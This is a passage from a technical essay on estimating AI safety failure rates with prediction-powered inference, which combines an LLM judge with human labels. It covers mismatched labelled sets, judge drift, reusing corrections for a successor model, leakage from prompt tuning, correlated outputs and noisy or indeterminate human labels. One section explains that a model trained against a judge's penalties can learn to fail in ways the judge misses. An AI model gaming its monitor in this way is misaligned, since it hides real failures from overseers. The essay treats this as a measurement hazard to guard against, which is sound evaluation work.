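For a safety evaluation, the greater danger is a judge that misses failures but raises few false alarms. Suppose the model fails 1% of the time and the judge has 60% recall and no false alarms. The judge's flag rate is then 0.6%, which is 0.4 percentage points too low, but with 100 human labels the rectifier has a standard error of 0.63 points. This bias can't be distinguished from zero with so few labels, so the prior pulls the estimate toward the judge's flag rate.

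## When the labelled sample no longer corrects the judge

Prediction-powered inference works with any judge, however inaccurate, but its guarantee needs four things from the data:

- People label a random sample of the judged population, or a sample with known probabilities.
- The evaluator settles on the judge before using the labels, and the same judge grades both sets.
- The outputs are independent of one another.
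- The human labels are true.

Song and colleagues note that the data can seldom reveal a biased sample or a judge that has already learned from the labels, so evaluators have to prevent both when they design the study.

### A labelled set with a different failure rate

Labelled sets often come from somewhere other than the traffic that the judge grades. A team may reuse last quarter's labels, or add known failures so that people have something to find. Write θ_L for the failure rate in the labelled set, and suppose the judge's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both sets. An estimate that gives the judge a weight of λ then averages

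θ_L + λ(r − a)(θ − θ_L)

The estimate starts at the labelled set's failure rate and moves a fraction λ(r − a) of the way to the true failure rate. For the example judge, r − a is 0.58. The tuned weight λ in the table is computed from the labelled set.

| Method | Weight λ | True rate 1%, labelled set 5% | True rate 3%, labelled set 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Tuned | 0.59 and 0.23 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
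| Plain | 1 | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.72 | 1.0% | 3.0% |

In the last column, the failure rate has tripled since people labelled the outputs, but the tuned estimate has barely moved. At the best weight, λ(r − a) equals ρ², so tuning removes the same share of the mismatch as of the variance, and that share is only 13% here.

Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each method estimates from the labelled set. The plain method estimates the average gap between judge and human labels, and Tenenbein's estimator uses the failure rates among flagged and unflagged outputs. These quantities depend on how common failures are. Rogan–Gladen uses only the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, which stay the same when the labelled set contains more failures of the same kind.

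Lee and colleagues checked this in a simulation of 10,000 runs, each with 1,000 judged and 200 labelled answers. The judge approved 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Accuracy was 50% in the judged set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Rogan–Gladen was unbiased throughout, while the other corrections were biased whenever the two accuracies differed. By the formula above, the plain method is off by 10 percentage points at either extreme, as much as the judge's raw score.

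The Rogan–Gladen estimate still has higher variance as a result. In the first case, where the true failure rate is 1%, its standard error is 0.79 percentage points with 1,000 human labels (50 of them failures) and 100,000 judge labels.

### When the judge's error rates differ too

The simulation gives the judge the same error rates in both sets, so it confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about real judges. Suppose the labelled prompts are more sensitive than ordinary traffic, and the judge wrongly flags 2.4% of acceptable outputs in the labelled set, compared with 2% in ordinary traffic. Rogan–Gladen then estimates a true failure rate of 1% as 0.31%. If instead the labelled failures are unusually blatant, and the judge catches 90% of them, compared with 60% in ordinary traffic, the estimate is 0.66%.

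Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for differences that the evaluator can observe, such as response length. The evaluator estimates separate error rates for short and long responses, corrects each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the judged set. This is harder when failures are rare, because each group needs its own labelled failures.

Selection that depends on the failure itself is harder to repair. Suppose user complaints make failures twice as likely as acceptable outputs to be labelled. If the true failure rate is 1%, the rate in the labelled set is then 1.98%, and the plain method gives an estimate of 1.41%. Comparing the judge's flag rates in the labelled and unlabelled sets is a sensible check, since they should be similar if the labelled set is a random sample. But the rates here are 3.15% and 2.58%, a difference of about one standard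 error with 1,000 labels, so the check would usually miss the problem.

Song and colleagues created this kind of selection in house-price data by making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to have a label. Every method they tried gave biased regression coefficients, including the analysis that used only the labelled houses.

### Carrying a correction over to the next model

Reusing the old model's labels for its successor is another case of mismatched sets. Fiedler shows that if the judge's error rates are the same for both models, only the Rogan–Gladen weight, 1/(r − a), removes the bias, so the evaluator can no longer choose the weight to reduce variance.

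In Fiedler's biology comparison, a shared correction reversed the sign of the difference between two models, and the judge's error rates made that risk clear, but they did not in the mathematics comparison. The true difference there was 0.3 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference in r − a included zero, so sharing a correction looked defensible. The shared correction still gave a difference of −8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. Power tuning with separate labels for each model gave −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true difference.

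Judge errors can also change when the developer uses the judge in training. Penalising outputs that the judge flags discourages the failures it catches but not the ones it misses. The model can reduce the penalty by making fewer of the failures the judge catches or by failing in ways the judge doesn't recognise, and both lower the judge's recall.

The next table applies corrections from an old model, which failed 1% of the time, to three possible successors. The example judge's false-alarm rate stays at 2%.

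| What changed | True rate | Recall | Plain method, old rectifier | Rogan–Gladen, old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all failures disappeared, whether flagged or not | 0.5% | 60% | 0.71% | 0.50% |
| Only flagged failures disappeared | 0.5% | 20% | 0.51% | 0.16% |
| Most flagged failures became unflagged ones | 1.0% | 10% | 0.50% | 0.14% |

The middle row reverses Lee and colleagues' result. The number of missed failures hasn't changed, so the old rectifier is still nearly right, but the old recall is badly wrong. In the last row the model is no safer, yet the estimated failure rate falls by half under one method and by 86% under the other.

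An evaluator who doesn't know which row applies needs new human labels on a random sample of the new model's outputs. With those, prediction-powered inference is unbiased again. It also makes sense to reserve one judge for measurement and never train against it.

### Tuning the judge on the labelled set

An evaluator who edits the judge's prompt after reading its mistakes on the labelled set can bias the estimate in either direction.

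In the earlier sample of 1,000 human labels, the judge raised 20 false alarms and missed four failures. Suppose the evaluator adds exceptions to the prompt that clear ten of the false alarms but rarely apply to other outputs. The rectifier falls from 1.6 to 0.6 percentage points, and the estimate rises from 0.98% to 1.98%. If the evaluator instead describes the four missed failures so specifically that the judge catches them but no additional failures, the rectifier rises to 2.0 points and the estimate falls to 0.58%. Either edit makes the estimate worse, but it also makes the judge look more accurate, so the interval narrows.

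Changing the judge between the labelled and unlabelled sets has a similar effect. If a provider updates the model behind the judge after the judge has graded the labelled set, and the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%, the estimate roughly doubles.

Song and colleagues measured how reusing labels affected interval coverage in their housing data. They trained a predictor on 2,000 labelled houses, then used half of those houses to correct it. For two of the four regression coefficients, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only 51% and 54% of the time. When they trained on separate houses, coverage was close to 90%. A flexible predictor can memorise far more than a prompt can, so tuning a single threshold should do much less harm.

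Sample splitting is the simplest repair. The evaluator tunes the judge on one part of the labelled set and computes the rectifier on the rest. This restores unbiasedness, but the labels used for tuning no longer contribute to the estimate. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use every label for both purposes:

1. Divide the labelled set into K parts, typically ten.
2. Build K judges, each tuned on all the parts except one.
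3. Run all K judges on the judged set and average their flag rates.
4. Grade each labelled output with the one judge that did not learn from it, and average J − Y to get the rectifier.
5. Subtract the rectifier from the average flag rate.

Each judge's errors on the part it wasn't trained on are typical of its errors on the judged set, because both are new to it. The estimate is therefore unbiased. The interval also requires the K judges to converge on the same predictions as the labelled set grows, because they share most of their training labels. Zrnic and Candès acknowledge that this is difficult to verify for a black-box model, but their intervals had the right coverage in practice. They were also narrower than those from sample splitting, including on Amazon deforestation data with 319 to 957 labels.

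The gain still depends on a good predictor. In Song and colleagues' tests, cross-prediction with a weak predictor gave intervals at least as wide as those from the labelled data alone.

For language-model judges, cross-prediction suits automated prompt optimisation or fine-tuning better than editing prompts by hand. An engineer who has read all the labelled outputs can't write ten prompts that each ignore a different tenth of them. Running ten judges on 100,000 outputs also requires a million gradings. Holding out a set of labels that nobody reads until the judge is final is less efficient but much easier to get right.

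### Outputs that fail together

Dependence between outputs leaves the estimate unbiased but makes the interval too narrow. Suppose the 1,000 labelled outputs come from 100 conversations, ten from each, and failures within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the human estimate is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be if the outputs were independent, so at θ = 1% the standard error is 0.61 percentage points instead of 0.31.

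The effect on a bound can be larger. If each conversation either fails throughout or not at all, 1,000 outputs from 100 conversations provide only as much information as 100 independent labels. If none of them fail, the upper bound is 3% rather than 0.3%. An evaluator can avoid this by labelling one output per conversation, or allow for it by resampling whole conversations when computing the interval. Fiedler likewise resamples whole questions when comparing models, so that both models' answers to a question stay together.

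### Errors in the human labels

Prediction-powered inference estimates the rate at which people would label outputs as failures. If people catch a share r_H of true failures and wrongly mark a share a_H of acceptable outputs, that rate is

θr_H + (1−θ)a_H

Suppose people catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 0.5% of acceptable outputs. If the true failure rate θ is 10%, they mark 9.45% of outputs as failures, which is close enough for most purposes. If θ is 1%, they mark 1.4%, and if θ is 0.1%, they mark 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate. About 85% of the outputs they mark as failures are then acceptable. Measured against these labels, a perfect judge would appear to have a recall of 15%, and the rectifier would change its correct flag rate of 0.1% to 0.59%.

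More labels of the same quality don't help, but better labels do, and some of these take little expert time when failures are rare. At θ = 0.1%, people would mark about six of 1,000 outputs as failures, and an expert can remove the false alarms by rereading all six. Finding the failures that people missed takes more work, because the expert has to check some of the other 994.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give a method for combining labels from ordinary annotators and an expert. The annotators label a random sample, and the expert reviews a random part of it, with known probabilities. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the judge. In tests on synthetic data and Wikipedia comments, its intervals kept their stated coverage. When the annotators' labels were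 informative, its error was 10–17% lower than with the expert's labels alone.

Every labelled output must have some chance of expert review, even when two annotators agree on it. Many teams send only disagreements to an expert, so mistakes that both annotators make go uncorrected. For rare failures, a low chance of review also brings back the problem of large weights.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels instead of relying on a trusted one. The method requires the labels' errors to be independent given the true label and the observed features of the output. This is a strong assumption for a panel of language-model judges, because language models often share mistakes.

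### Outputs with no single right label

Sometimes careful raters disagree because the definition of a failure doesn't settle the case. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates this indeterminacy from ordinary mistakes. It compares forced choice, where a rater must pick one answer, with "response sets", where a rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. It proves that forced choices alone can't show how many raters thought both answers were reasonable.

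Suppose 1% of outputs are clear failures and another 2% could reasonably be labelled either way. Raters who pass the ambiguous outputs will report a 1% failure rate, and raters who flag them will report 3%. Prediction-powered inference would reproduce whichever figure the raters report.

In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, forced choices, compared with response sets, understated how common a property was. For 30% of items, decisions based on a single rating differed from those based on the whole population of raters. That figure is probably too high for most safety evaluations, because the simulation drew raters' opinions uniformly from all possible distributions, which makes many items ambiguous.

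Indeterminacy also affects the choice of judge, because a language model may resolve doubtful cases differently from people. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that these results cast doubt on the reliability of prediction-powered inference. The estimator still works, but it may be estimating something the evaluator didn't intend. They propose adding an option such as "maybe" for outputs where both answers are reasonable. In the simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced-choice ratings. An evaluator can then run the estimator twice, counting the doubtful outputs first as acceptable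 and then as failures, and publish both rates.
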